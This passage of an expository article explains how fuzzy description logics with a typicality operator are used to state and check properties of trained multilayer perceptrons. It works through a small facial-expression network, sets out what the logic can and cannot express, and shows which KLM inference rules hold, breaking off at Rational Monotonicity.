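# Verifying conditional and typicality properties of neural networks with description logics

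## Networks, concepts and typical cases

Description logics are formal languages for stating how classes relate to one another, such as that every penguin is a bird and that no bird is a fish. Since 2020, a group of researchers at Italian universities has applied these languages to trained neural networks. They treat each unit of a network as a class, and the unit's activation on an input is the degree to which the input belongs to that class. Researchers can then write a claim about the network's behavior as a formula and use a program to compute whether the formula is true.

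In *A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality*, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify facial expressions from coded facial muscle movements, which psychologists call action units (AUs). They asked whether the typical happy faces, meaning those with the highest output for happiness, show AU12, the pull on the lip corners that makes a smile. They write this as T(happiness) ⊑ au12 ≥ α, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the test is.

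Accuracy on a test set does not answer this, because it measures only the share of images on which the network's label matches the one people gave, without considering AU12. Two networks could label the same share of faces correctly while one gives its top happiness scores to broad smiles and the other to faces with raised cheeks and still lips. Accuracy also counts a face that barely gets the label "happy" the same as one with an output of 0.99, whereas the statement concerns only the highest outputs. A trained network classifies a new face quickly, but, as Alviano and colleagues point out, it provides no comparable way to check a general statement about what it has learned.

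### Units and weights

The networks are multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered kind in which every computing unit does the same small calculation. Unit k receives signals x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by the weight on its connection and sums the products:

u_k = w_k1·x₁ + w_k2·x₂ + … + w_kn·xₙ

It then adds a constant, the bias b_k, and applies an activation function φ to get its output:

y_k = φ(u_k + b_k)

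Alviano and colleagues treat the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the sum u_k includes it and the output is y_k = φ(u_k). A common choice for φ is the logistic function, φ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which maps every real number to a value between 0 and 1. The logical interpretation requires activations in that range. The hyperbolic tangent, another standard choice, ranges from −1 to 1, so its values would need rescaling.

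In a feedforward network, signals pass from the input units through one or more hidden layers to the output without looping back. The definitions also cover networks with loops, assuming that for each input the network settles into a stationary state in which the equations hold for all units at once. The logic applies to the network only after training has fixed its weights.

An invented network with three inputs and one output is small enough to follow by hand. The inputs Smile (s), Frown (f) and Cheek (c) run from 0 to 1 and measure how far a face shows a smile, a frown and raised cheeks. The output is

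Happy = φ(−2 + 6s − 4f + 6c)

with φ the logistic function. Smiling and raised cheeks push the output up, and frowning pulls it down. A face with all three inputs at 0 gets φ(−2), or about 0.119. Four sample faces cover most of the range:

| Input | Smile | Frown | Cheek | Weighted sum with bias | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| x2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.881 |
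| x3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.832 |
| x4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.018 |

### Concepts, inclusions and degrees

In a description logic, a concept is a named class, such as Bird or Tall, or a combination of classes. The combinations used here are "and" (C ⊓ D), "or" (C ⊔ D) and "not" (¬C). Full description logics also have roles, which are relations between individuals and can define classes such as people who have a tall friend. The group uses only the boolean part of the language, without roles, because a network's inputs are not related to one another.

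An inclusion C ⊑ D means that every C is a D. Whether it is true depends on the interpretation, which is a set of objects together with a rule that determines which objects belong to which concepts. In ordinary two-valued logic, the inclusion is true in an interpretation if the set of Cs is a subset of the set of Ds.

Alviano and colleagues build an interpretation from a network as follows. They choose a non-empty set of input vectors Δ, for instance the test set, as the domain. They give a concept name C_k to each unit k of interest, which may be an input, hidden or output unit. Then they let the membership degree of input x in C_k be the activation of the unit:

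C_k(x) = y_k(x)

So x2 belongs to Happy to degree 0.881 and to Frown to degree 0.2. Because membership now comes in degrees, the construction needs a fuzzy description logic, in which "and", "or", "not" and "implies" are functions on numbers from 0 to 1. Several families of such functions exist, and they give different answers. The main ones, for degrees a and b, are these:

| | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
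|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | min(a, b) | max(a + b − 1, 0) | a·b |
| a or b | max(a, b) | min(a + b, 1) | a + b − a·b |
| a implies b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | min(1 − a + b, 1) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |
| not a | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 − a | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 |

The group's experiments use the Gödel functions, but replace Gödel negation with 1 − a, where a is the degree being negated. Gödel negation gives 0 for any degree above 0, so x2, which frowns to degree 0.2, would have degree 0 in ¬Frown, the same as a face that frowns to degree 1. With 1 − a, x2 has degree 0.8 in ¬Frown.

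An inclusion C ⊑ D also has a degree, which is the lowest value of "C(x) implies D(x)" over all inputs x in the domain (the infimum, if the domain is infinite). The expression C ⊑ D ≥ α means that this degree is at least α. Description logicians call C ⊑ D a strict inclusion because it allows no exceptions.

Under the Gödel functions, the degree of Happy ⊑ Smile on the four faces is 0.6, the lowest value of the implication at any face. The implication has the value 1 at x1, where Happy is 0.995 and Smile is 1, and at x4, where Happy is 0.018 and Smile is 0.2. At x2 and x3 Happy exceeds Smile, so the value is the degree of Smile, which is 0.8 at x2 and 0.6 at x3. The lowest value also occurs at x3 under the Łukasiewicz and product functions, but the degree is 0.768 under Łukasiewicz and 0.721 under product. The inclusion therefore fails a threshold of 0.7 under Gödel and passes it under the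 other two, so it is worth checking which functions were used for any published figure.

Gödel implication can also drop sharply when two degrees barely differ. Suppose a face had a Happy degree of 0.21 and a Smile degree of 0.20. That face alone would pull Happy ⊑ Smile down to 0.20. The degree of a strict inclusion over a network can therefore depend on inputs that barely belong to the class, which are not usually the inputs of interest when asking what characterizes the faces a network classifies as happy.

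### The typicality operator

The typicality operator T deals with this by keeping only the inputs most typical of a concept. Alviano and colleagues define a preference relation for each concept C, in which x comes before y, written x <_C y, if C(x) > C(y). The "smaller" element is the more typical one, a convention from the older logics. Each concept has its own ordering. For example, x2 comes before x4 with respect to Happy but after it with respect to Frown.

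The concept T(C) then has the following degrees:

T(C)(x) = C(x), if C(x) > 0 and no y in Δ has C(y) > C(x)

T(C)(x) = 0, otherwise

The typical inputs of a concept C are those with the highest degree of membership in C, provided that degree is above zero. They need not be frequent or average. A typical input's degree of typicality equals its degree in C, and every other input's is 0. If several inputs tie for the highest degree, all of them are typical. If any input belongs to C to a degree above zero, at least one input is typical of C. This always holds for a finite sample. For infinite domains, the definition relies on an assumption, common in fuzzy description logic, that the relevant highest and lowest values are reached.

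On the four faces, T(Happy) is 0.995 at x1 and 0 at the others. The typicality inclusion T(Happy) ⊑ Smile has degree 1 because T(Happy) never exceeds Smile, which is 1 at x1 and at least 0 elsewhere. The strict inclusion Happy ⊑ Smile has degree only 0.6 on the same faces. With Gödel functions, T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α holds exactly when every typical input x has either C(x) ≤ D(x) or D(x) ≥ α.

T also applies to compound concepts. Each face's degree for Happy ⊓ Frown is the smaller of its values in the two columns, which gives 0 for x1, 0.2 for x2, 0 for x3 and 0.018 for x4. The typical happy-and-frowning face is therefore x2, which is not typical of either Happy or Frown.

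Earlier papers from the group used a crisp T, which gave every typical input the degree 1. Under that definition, T(Happy) ⊑ Happy would hold on the sample only to degree 0.995, because typical inputs would have degree 1 in T(Happy) but 0.995 in Happy, and 1 implies 0.995 to degree 0.995. This is odd, since the inclusion means "typical happy faces are happy". *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (2021) left open whether a non-crisp definition could replace it, perhaps one modelled on fuzzy treatments of linguistic hedges (words such as "very"). Alviano and colleagues adopted the graded definition above, under which the inclusion holds to degree 1.

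The two ways to verify a typicality inclusion are model checking and entailment. Model checking evaluates the inclusion in one interpretation, here the one built from a finite set of sample inputs. Entailment requires the inclusion to be true in all canonical models of a knowledge base built from the network's weights. These models contain every combination of degrees the weights allow, so for a feedforward network they cover every possible input.

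The choice matters because T(C) depends on what else is in the domain. On the four faces, T(Happy) ⊑ Cheek has degree only 0.2, since x1 is the typical happy face and its cheeks are barely raised. Adding a fifth face, (1, 0, 1), displaces x1 as the typical happy face, because the new face is Happy to a degree of more than 0.9999. The same inclusion then has degree 1, though the network has not changed.

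### From conditionals to networks

The typicality inclusion derives from the conditional of philosophical logic. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so it poorly captures sentences such as "if A were the case, then B would be". David Lewis and others developed conditional logics in the 1970s to handle such hypothetical and counterfactual reasoning, according to the introduction of *On a plausible concept-wise multipreference semantics and its relations with self-organising maps* (2020).

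Researchers in artificial intelligence had a related problem with everyday generalisations such as "birds fly", which should let us conclude that a given bird flies, but withdraw that conclusion if we learn that the bird is a penguin. Classical logic can't represent this because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. In 1990 Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, defined five families of consequence relations that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, and matched each family's rules of inference with a class of models. In the preferential models, on which T is based, some possible situations are preferred to others, and "normally, if A then B" is true if B holds in the most preferred situations where A holds. Their rules, now known as the KLM postulates, are still the usual test for such logics.

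Researchers extended this approach to description logics some years later. People who build large taxonomies want subclasses to inherit properties from the classes above them, but with exceptions, which strict inclusions don't allow. Giordano, Gliozzi, Olivetti and Pozzato proposed a preferential description logic in 2007, and Britz, Heidema and Meyer published a preferential version of inclusion the year after. The T operator became a way to directly write inclusions that allow exceptions. According to *Reasoning about Typicality and Probabilities in Preferential Description Logics* (2020), T(C) is intended to select the typical or normal instances of C.

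However, a single ordering from normal to abnormal is too coarse for some purposes. Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré (2021), in *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences*, give the example of two stimuli, one the more typical horse and the other the more typical zebra. Giordano and Theseider Dupré had already introduced a "concept-wise" semantics with a separate preference relation for each concept. This semantics makes typicality relative to a category, so it is natural to try it on networks that sort inputs into categories.

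The first networks interpreted this way, in 2020, were self-organising maps, which psychologists have proposed as a model of how people generalise categories. A map is a grid of units, each with a vector of weights as long as the input. For each input, training finds the best-matching unit, whose vector is closest to the input, and moves that vector and those of neighbouring units closer to it. Similar inputs therefore end up near each other on the grid. Because a map has no output unit for a category such as "horse" whose activation could serve as a degree, the logical reading takes its ordering from a distance measure due to Gliozzi and Plunkett. For a stimulus y and a category C, the measure divides the distance from y to the nearest of C's best-matching units by the largest distance between any known member of C and its own best-matching unit. The smaller the ratio, the more typical the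 stimulus. A follow-up paper, *A conditional, a fuzzy and a probabilistic interpretation of self-organising maps* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021), added a fuzzy reading and derived a probabilistic one from it.

Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) next turned to multilayer perceptrons in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*. They used unit activations to define the orderings and gave three versions of the semantics: one with two truth values and multiple preferences, one purely fuzzy, and one that combined the two. They also translated the network itself into a set of weighted typicality inclusions, and the entailment method depends on this translation.

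To find the typical instances of a compound concept, such as employed students, their two-valued version merged the separate orderings into a global one. It used the Pareto rule, under which x comes before y overall if x is ahead on at least one concept and behind on none. This rule leaves many pairs unranked. Applied to the activations in the small example, it could not order x2 and x4, because x2 leads on Happy and x4 on Frown. The version of Alviano and colleagues does not use a global ordering. Its fuzzy functions compute a degree for Happy ⊓ Frown directly, and that degree determines the ordering for the compound concept.

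*Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (2024) extends the logic by combining many-valued typicality with time. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) returns to two truth values to add conditionals to answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy given rules.

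## What typicality statements can and cannot express

Most of the statements that Alviano and colleagues tested on trained networks have the form T(E) ⊑ F ≥ α, where E is an output class and F is a boolean combination of inputs. The language also allows the signs ≤, > and <, and T can appear on the right or on both sides. The table gives examples with their degrees on the four sample faces, computed with the Gödel functions and 1 − a for negation.

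| Statement | In words | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Happy ⊑ Smile | Every happy face smiles | 0.6 |
| T(Happy) ⊑ Smile | Typical happy faces smile | 1 |
| Smile ⊑ Happy | Every smiling face is happy | 0.018 |
| Smile ⊑ T(Happy) | Every smiling face is a typical happy face | 0 |
| T(Smile) ⊑ T(Happy) | Typical smiling faces are typical happy faces | 0.995 |
| Frown ⊑ ¬T(Happy) | No frowning face is a typical happy face | 1 |
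| Happy(x2) | x2 is a happy face | 0.881 |

Smile ⊑ Happy, the converse of Happy ⊑ Smile, means that a smile is enough for the network to give a high output. Its degree is only 0.018 because x4 smiles to degree 0.2 but is barely Happy. Smile ⊑ T(Happy) is far more demanding. Under the Gödel functions, F ⊑ T(E) has degree 0 if any input belongs to F to a nonzero degree but is not a typical E, and x2 is such an input here. Alviano and colleagues mention this form, but their reported tests put the output class on the left. T(Smile) ⊑ T(Happy) is easier to satisfy, since it only requires the input with the highest degree of Smile to also have the highest degree of Happy.

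A statement with ≥ is true only if every input in the domain passes. With ≤ and a threshold below 1, a single input is enough to make the statement true. For example, T(Happy) ⊑ Cheek ≤ 0.2 is true on the four faces because of x1 alone.

A degree of 1 is also weaker than it sounds. Under the older crisp T, T(A) ⊑ C ≥ 1 required every typical A to belong fully to C. *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* describes this as rather strong and considers T(A) ⊑ C > 0 as a weak alternative. With the graded T, the typical As need only belong to C at least as much as they belong to A, which is a weak requirement when their membership in A is low. If the sample contained only x4, this frowning face would be the typical happy face, with degree 0.018, and T(Happy) ⊑ Smile would have degree 1. If no input belonged to Happy, T(Happy) ⊑ D would have degree 1 for every D. Interpreting a verdict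 therefore requires first checking the highest degree to which any input belongs to the class.

Hidden units can also appear on either side of an inclusion. If H is a hidden unit, T(H) ⊑ Smile ⊔ Cheek tests whether the inputs that activate H most show a smile or raised cheeks. Unlike AU12, which psychologists have defined, H has no meaning assigned in advance, so the other side of the inclusion needs units that people can interpret. The degrees must also lie between 0 and 1. The hidden units in the four-emotion network of Alviano and colleagues use ReLU, which returns any positive sum unchanged, so their activations would need rescaling first. The hidden units in their happiness-only network need no rescaling because that network uses the logistic function throughout.

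Statements about single inputs, such as Happy(x2) ≥ 0.8, need names for individuals, which the role-free logic in *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back* (2021) includes. Checking Happy(x2) only requires running the network on x2. The statement T(Happy)(x1) > 0 is more informative because it depends on every other input in the domain.

The only firm restriction is that T may not appear inside another T. T(T(Happy)) would add nothing, since the inputs with the highest degree in T(Happy) are the typical happy faces. But the restriction also excludes T(T(Happy) ⊓ Frown), which would pick out the most frowning of the typical happy faces. Weighted inclusions in a knowledge base are more restricted, since they allow T only on the left.

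### Strict and typical inclusions on the same faces

Happy ⊑ Smile and T(Happy) ⊑ Smile have different degrees because different faces can lower each one. The columns marked "implies" give the Gödel implication at each face.

| Input | Happy | Smile | Happy implies Smile | T(Happy) | T(Happy) implies Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.881 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
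| x3 | 0.832 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| x4 | 0.018 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest value | | | 0.6 | | 1 |

Under T, x2 and x3 drop out and x1 alone decides the result.

Adding T to the left side of an inclusion never lowers its degree, whichever family of functions is used, because T(C)(x) is never greater than C(x) and lowering the first argument of an implication never lowers its value. So if a strict inclusion passes a threshold, its typical version does too. Adding T to the right side never raises the degree, so the degree of Smile ⊑ T(Happy) is at most that of Smile ⊑ Happy.

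A typicality inclusion and its strict version can differ widely on real data. On one of Alviano and colleagues' test sets, with degrees rounded to fifths, T(happiness) ⊑ au12 held at 2/5, while happiness ⊑ au12 failed even at 1/5. The strict version fails at 1/5 only if some face has a happiness output that rounds to at least 1/5 and an AU12 value that rounds to 0.

### Properties that compare two inputs

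People often want a network to be locally robust and monotonic, but the fragment without roles cannot express either property because both involve pairs of inputs. Local robustness means that a small change to an input leaves the output nearly the same. Monotonicity means that raising one feature of an input while holding the others fixed never lowers the output. In the fragment without roles, the value of a strict inclusion at an input depends only on that input's own degrees, and T adds only a comparison with the highest degree in the domain.

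Inclusions with no T, or with T on the left only, cannot express robustness. If such an inclusion is true on each of two sets of inputs, it is also true on the two sets combined, because every input keeps its degrees and any input that is typical in the combined set was already typical in its own set. A robustness requirement can hold on each set and fail on the combined one. Suppose it requires that two faces differing by at most 0.1 on each input differ by at most 0.05 on Happy. The face x2, which is (0.8, 0.2, 0), has a Happy degree of 0.881, and the face (0.7, 0.2, 0) has a degree of 0.802. Each face on its own meets the requirement trivially, but together they break it because their Happy degrees differ by 0.079.

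The proof does not extend directly to statements with T on the right, because an input that is typical in one set may not be typical when the sets are combined. Even on the right, T compares an input only with the highest degree in the domain, not with its neighbours.

Typicality statements cannot express monotonicity either. The example network is monotone in Smile because the weight is +6 and the logistic function is increasing. The inclusion Smile ⊑ Happy does not express this property. Its degree on the four faces is only 0.018, and that value does not measure how Happy changes when a given face smiles more.

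### Linking nearby inputs with a role

The full logic does have roles. In an example from Alviano and colleagues, Bob has one parent who is tall to degree 0.5 and another who is tall to degree 0.9, so under the Gödel functions he belongs to ∃hasParent.Tall ("has a tall parent") to degree 0.9. The universal counterpart is

(∀r.C)(x) = the lowest value, over all y, of "r(x, y) implies C(y)"

Suppose near(x, y) is 1 if x and y differ by at most 0.1 on each input, and 0 otherwise. Then (∀near.Happy)(x) is the lowest Happy degree among the inputs near x, counting x itself. Local robustness at x2 becomes

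(∀near.Happy)(x2) ≥ 0.5

Over all possible inputs, the lowest Happy degree near x2 is 0.731, at (0.7, 0.3, 0), where the weighted sum is 1.0. The statement is true, and no nearby face falls below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

Robustness at every input is harder to express correctly. The natural candidate is Happy ⊑ ∀near.Happy. Under the Łukasiewicz functions, its degree is exactly 1 minus the largest difference in Happy between two nearby inputs, so a threshold of 0.95 gives the requirement used above. Under the Gödel functions, however, two nearby faces with Happy degrees of 0.10 and 0.09 would lower the inclusion's degree to 0.09, even though their degrees are almost equal.

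Monotonicity can be expressed under any of the three families. Let moreSmile(x, y) be 1 if y smiles at least as much as x and has the same Frown and Cheek, and 0 otherwise. The statement Happy ⊑ ∀moreSmile.Happy ≥ 1 is then true exactly when more smiling never lowers Happy, because in all three families an implication equals 1 exactly when the degree of its antecedent is no greater than that of its consequent.

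A role "near" would be enough in principle, but someone has to supply it. The concept constructors cannot define it from the input values, because they combine degrees and do not measure the distance between two objects. For a finite sample, a program could compute the nearby pairs and add them to the interpretation, but samples are sparse. No two of the four faces are within 0.1 of each other on every input, so (∀near.Happy)(x2) on the sample is just x2's own degree, 0.881, and passing the test shows almost nothing about how the network behaves on nearby inputs.

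With entailment, the problem is instead that models of the knowledge base could interpret the role near in any way, unless extra conditions tied it to the inputs. Canonical models would not fix this, because their definition does not mention roles.

Neither implemented method handles roles. The interpretation that Alviano and colleagues build for model checking has none, and Giordano and Theseider Dupré's *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* restricts its entailment method to the boolean fragment, which excludes roles and the ∀ and ∃ constructions. Dedicated robustness verifiers, by contrast, start from this kind of question about neighbouring inputs.

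### Frequencies and cut-offs

The worst typical input sets the degree of a typicality statement, however many others there are, so a degree of 0.9 doesn't mean that the statement holds in 90% of cases. If 999 typical happy faces smile fully and one smiles to degree 0.1, T(Happy) ⊑ Smile has degree 0.1. It would have the same degree if there were only two typical happy faces, one smiling fully and the other to degree 0.1. Expressing "most happy faces smile" requires some way of counting, and the group has computed conditional probabilities of fuzzy events on samples for this purpose.

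Other description logics have relevant features. *A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination* (2018) combines a typicality logic with a probabilistic semantics, but a probability attached to an inclusion is not necessarily a share of the inputs. The language of fuzzyDL, a reasoner for fuzzy description logics, includes "sigma-count" concepts, according to *Fuzzy OWL 2 Reasoning* (2026). In fuzzy logic, a sigma-count measures the size of a class by adding up its members' degrees of membership.

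fuzzyDL also has threshold concepts, which would help with a gap between strict and typical inclusions. The concept [≥ w] C keeps the degree C(x) if it is at least w and replaces it with 0 otherwise. The typicality logic attaches its thresholds to whole statements and not to concepts, so it has no direct way to write "the faces that the network labels happy", meaning those with an output of at least 0.5.

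On the four faces, [≥ 0.5] Happy ⊑ Smile has degree 0.6, because x3 is still included. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 leaves only x1 and x2, and the degree rises to 0.8. At 0.9 only x1 remains, and the degree is 1. For somebody deciding whether to rely on a classifier, the 0.5 version is probably more relevant than the strict inclusion, which depends on faces with a low degree of Happy, or the typical one, which here depends on a single face.

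### Other logics of typicality

The fuzzy logic used for networks is related to ALC+T, a two-valued logic that Giordano, Gliozzi, Olivetti and Pozzato built by adding T to ALC, a standard description logic with roles. ALC+T can express statements that combine typicality with relations, such as "typical students have classes", but the implemented methods for networks cannot handle them. ALC+T has no degrees of membership, so an input either belongs to Happy or does not, and the logic could not distinguish the outputs 0.881 and 0.832.

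Propositional typicality logic has no individuals or roles, and adds an operator • to propositional logic. Booth, Casini and colleagues (2018) define it in *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* using ranked interpretations, which give more normal situations lower ranks. •A is true in the lowest-ranked situations where A is true, so the conditional "normally, if A then B" is written •A → B.

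The typicality operator can also appear where a conditional cannot, as in o → ¬•b, "ostriches are not typical birds". Alviano and colleagues compare their ban on nesting the operator to this logic, but its grammar allows nesting. Earlier work by Booth and colleagues implies that sentences without nesting can express everything that nested ones can. That result is for a logic with two truth values and a single ordering, so it may not hold for the fuzzy logic.

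Booth and colleagues show that this freedom adds expressive power. With two atoms p and q, no set of conditionals is equivalent to the sentence •p. For •p to be true throughout an interpretation, p must be true in every possible situation and all of those situations must share one rank. Suppose the possible situations are "p and q" and "p and not q". If they have equal rank, the conditional "if A, normally B" is true only when B is true in every possible situation where A is true. The conditional then remains true if one situation becomes more normal than the other, because the most normal situations where A is true are still among those situations. Conditionals therefore cannot enforce the equal rank that •p requires.

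The defeasible inclusions of Britz, Heidema and Meyer are conditionals in which the inclusion sign itself allows exceptions. Their basic form corresponds to T(C) ⊑ D, but it has no separate concept for typical Cs that can be negated, placed on the right of an inclusion or applied to a named individual. Frown ⊑ ¬T(Happy), for example, has no direct counterpart. According to Alviano and colleagues, Britz and Varzinczak later extended this work by attaching several preference relations to roles, which they used to define quantifiers and role inclusions that allow exceptions.

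Allowing the operator on the right makes it harder to settle what should follow from a knowledge base. Booth and colleagues prove that six individually reasonable requirements on entailment cannot all hold at once in their logic. Their counterexample has two premises: normal situations satisfy p, and typical non-p situations are typical q situations. Under two of the requirements, we should not conclude that p is always true or that normal situations lack q, because neither follows in every ranked model. But the rule of rational monotonicity then yields "typical q situations satisfy p". Since typical non-p situations are typical q situations, they would also satisfy p, which is possible only if there are no non-p situations. That makes p always true, which contradicts the requirements. Booth and colleagues conclude that such a logic needs more than one kind of entailment. Model checking avoids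 this difficulty because it evaluates statements in one given interpretation.

Propositional typicality logic also has only one ordering, so it cannot place x2 ahead of x4 for Happy and behind it for Frown.

A single ranking lets a logic express what is normal overall. In propositional typicality logic, •⊤ → p means that the most normal situations satisfy p, where ⊤ is the sentence that is always true. In the fuzzy logic, every input belongs to ⊤ to degree 1, so every input is typical of ⊤ and T(⊤) ⊑ D is equivalent to ⊤ ⊑ D. The fuzzy logic can therefore describe typical happy faces or typical frowning faces, but it cannot single out faces that are typical overall.

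Porello, Galliani and colleagues instead use operators that others also call perceptron connectives. As Alviano and colleagues describe it, Wᵗ(C₁ : w₁, …, Cₙ : wₙ) adds up the weights of the concepts an object belongs to and tests whether the sum reaches t. In the example network, W²(Smile : 6, Frown : −4, Cheek : 6) contains the faces whose sum before the bias is at least 2, which are those with Happy at 0.5 or more. This expresses the output unit as a single concept, whereas the typicality approach needs a weighted inclusion for each connection. But membership is two-valued, so a face either smiles or doesn't, and the operator can't represent x2 and x3 exactly. fuzzyDL has weighted sums of graded concepts, but *Fuzzy OWL 2 Reasoning* gives a range of 0 to 1 for their weights, which rules out the −4 on Frown.

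A related operator, W^max, selects the objects that best satisfy a weighted combination of concepts. It behaves much like T on a unit whose activation function is increasing. W^max can be defined with a universal modality, an operator that refers to every object in the domain, so it stays within monotonic logic. Alviano and colleagues state that entailment from their weighted knowledge bases is nonmonotonic and that no monotonic description logic can encode it.

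### Whether the highest activation is typical

The definition of T does not guarantee that typical instances are common or close to the average, which is what people usually mean by "typical". Suppose the example network had a fourth input, Nose, for a wrinkled nose, and had learned a weight of +1 for it from an accidental pattern in the training data. Over all possible inputs, the only typical happy face would then have a full smile, raised cheeks, no frown and a fully wrinkled nose. T(Happy) ⊑ Nose would have degree 1, although hardly anyone would describe a typical happy face as having a wrinkled nose.

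Very small differences can also decide which input is typical. The face x1, with inputs (1, 0, 0.2), has a Happy degree of 0.9945. The nearly identical face (0.99, 0, 0.22) has 0.9948, so adding it to the sample would remove x1 from the typical happy faces. Rounding the activations, as the group's experiments do, gives such faces the same degree.

Alviano and colleagues interpret T more narrowly than the phrase "normally, Cs are Ds" suggests. In their view, T(E) ⊑ F ≥ α concerns the inputs that the network places in E with the highest degree, and could be seen as describing the network's prototype of E. This fits their use of typicality in an example of a weighted knowledge base, where the properties of a typical student have weights of 80 for being young, 90 for having classes and −20 for having a scholarship. A young student with classes and no scholarship scores 170, and an older one with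 classes and a scholarship scores 70. The scores depend on how many of the characteristic properties a student has, not on how many such students there are.

On this reading, the wrinkled nose is a useful finding because developers would want to know that the network learned it. But the reading limits what a positive result can support. "The network's top-scoring happy faces smile" may be true even if many of the faces it labels happy in ordinary use do not smile. The choice of domain also matters. A sample of photographs contains only expressions that somebody made, while the set of all possible inputs includes combinations that no face can produce. Strict inclusions can exclude some of these. For example, au9 ⊔ au10 ⊔ au17 ⊑ ⊥ ≥ 1, where ⊥ is the empty concept, restricts the inputs to those in which all three action units are 0.

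A different measure of typicality would come closer to the everyday sense. For example, the distance measure the group used for self-organising maps rates inputs as more typical the more they resemble known members of a category. The same measure could be tried with a multilayer perceptron, but the degree of membership would then no longer equal the unit's activation, and the translation of the network's weights into weighted inclusions depends on that equality.

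## Which rules of inference the logic obeys

Each check tests one statement, but developers often want to combine results. For example, one check might show that typical happy faces smile, and another that they have raised cheeks. A developer might then want to conclude, without a third check, that typical happy faces do both, or that typical members of the narrower class "happy with raised cheeks" also smile. The logic's rules of inference determine whether these conclusions follow.

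A strict inclusion always stays true when its left side is narrowed. If every happy face smiles, so does every happy face with raised cheeks. Narrowing can make a typicality inclusion false, because the narrower class can have different typical members. The KLM postulates specify which inferences remain reasonable when a logic allows exceptions.

### The six postulates

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor call a set of conditionals preferential if it obeys six rules. Alviano and colleagues rewrite these rules for degrees by requiring each inclusion to hold at degree 1. In the table, "valid" means true in every interpretation.

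| Rule | In words | In T notation |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Typical Cs are Cs | T(C) ⊑ C ≥ 1 |
| Left Logical Equivalence | Equivalent classes have the same typical properties | If A ⊑ B ≥ 1 and B ⊑ A ≥ 1 are valid and T(A) ⊑ C ≥ 1, then T(B) ⊑ C ≥ 1 |
| Right Weakening | A typical property can be replaced by a broader one | If C ⊑ D ≥ 1 is valid and T(A) ⊑ C ≥ 1, then T(A) ⊑ D ≥ 1 |
| And | Two typical properties can be joined | If T(A) ⊑ C ≥ 1 and T(A) ⊑ D ≥ 1, then T(A) ⊑ C ⊓ D ≥ 1 |
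| Or | A typical property of two classes is typical of their union | If T(A) ⊑ C ≥ 1 and T(B) ⊑ C ≥ 1, then T(A ⊔ B) ⊑ C ≥ 1 |
| Cautious Monotonicity | A class can be narrowed by one of its typical properties | If T(A) ⊑ D ≥ 1 and T(A) ⊑ C ≥ 1, then T(A ⊓ D) ⊑ C ≥ 1 |

According to Kraus and colleagues, Dov Gabbay had proposed Reflexivity, Cautious Monotonicity and a rule called Cut as the three minimal conditions for a nonmonotonic logic before this list existed. Cut works in the opposite direction to Cautious Monotonicity. If typical As are Ds, and typical members of A ⊓ D are Cs, then typical As are Cs. Cut follows from the six rules, so the table does not list it.

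In two-valued logic the six rules are also complete. *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (Lehmann and Magidor, 1992) restates the earlier result that a conditional is true in all preferential models of a knowledge base exactly when the six rules can derive it. Alviano and colleagues' theorem for degrees covers soundness, meaning that the rules never lead from true statements to a false one. A set of verified statements may also have consequences that these rules cannot derive.

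### Why they hold at degree 1

Alviano and colleagues prove that, with the Gödel functions, all six rules hold in every interpretation. With these functions, an implication has the value 1 exactly when the first degree is no greater than the second. Reflexivity therefore holds because a typical C has the same degree in T(C) as in C. The And rule holds because, if a typical A's degree in A is no greater than its degrees in C and D, it is also no greater than the smaller of the two.

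Cautious Monotonicity is harder to check. Suppose T(A) ⊑ D ≥ 1 and T(A) ⊑ C ≥ 1 both hold. Then every typical A-element y satisfies A(y) ≤ D(y) and A(y) ≤ C(y).

Now take any x that is typical of A ⊓ D. It must also be typical of A. If it were not, some typical A, again called y, would have A(y) > A(x). Since A(y) ≤ D(y), the smaller of y's two degrees is A(y), so

(A ⊓ D)(y) = A(y) > A(x) ≥ (A ⊓ D)(x)

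But then y would have a higher degree in A ⊓ D than x, so x would not be typical of A ⊓ D. So x must be typical of A, which means that A(x) ≤ D(x) and A(x) ≤ C(x). Its degree in A ⊓ D is therefore A(x), which is no greater than C(x), and the implication has the value 1. For every input that is not typical of A ⊓ D, the left side has degree 0, so the implication also has the value 1.

Alviano and colleagues also state the stronger property that if T(A) ⊑ D ≥ 1, then T(A) and T(A ⊓ D) have the same degrees everywhere. For example, if a check shows at degree 1 that typical happy faces smile, then "typical happy faces" and "typical happy, smiling faces" are the same inputs, and any result about one applies to the other.

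The rules hold in each interpretation separately, so they apply both to model checking on a sample and to entailment. If the premises are true in all models of a knowledge base, so is the conclusion. But the premises must concern the same domain. And cannot combine a result from the training set with one from the test set, because the typical happy faces in the two sets may differ. None of the six rules contains a negation, so the result also covers the group's experiments, which use 1 − a for negation.

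### Rational Monotonicity

Lehmann and Magidor wanted a seventh rule, which allows more narrowing than Cautious Monotonicity. Rational Monotonicity lets us narrow A to A ⊓ B unless typical As are non-Bs:

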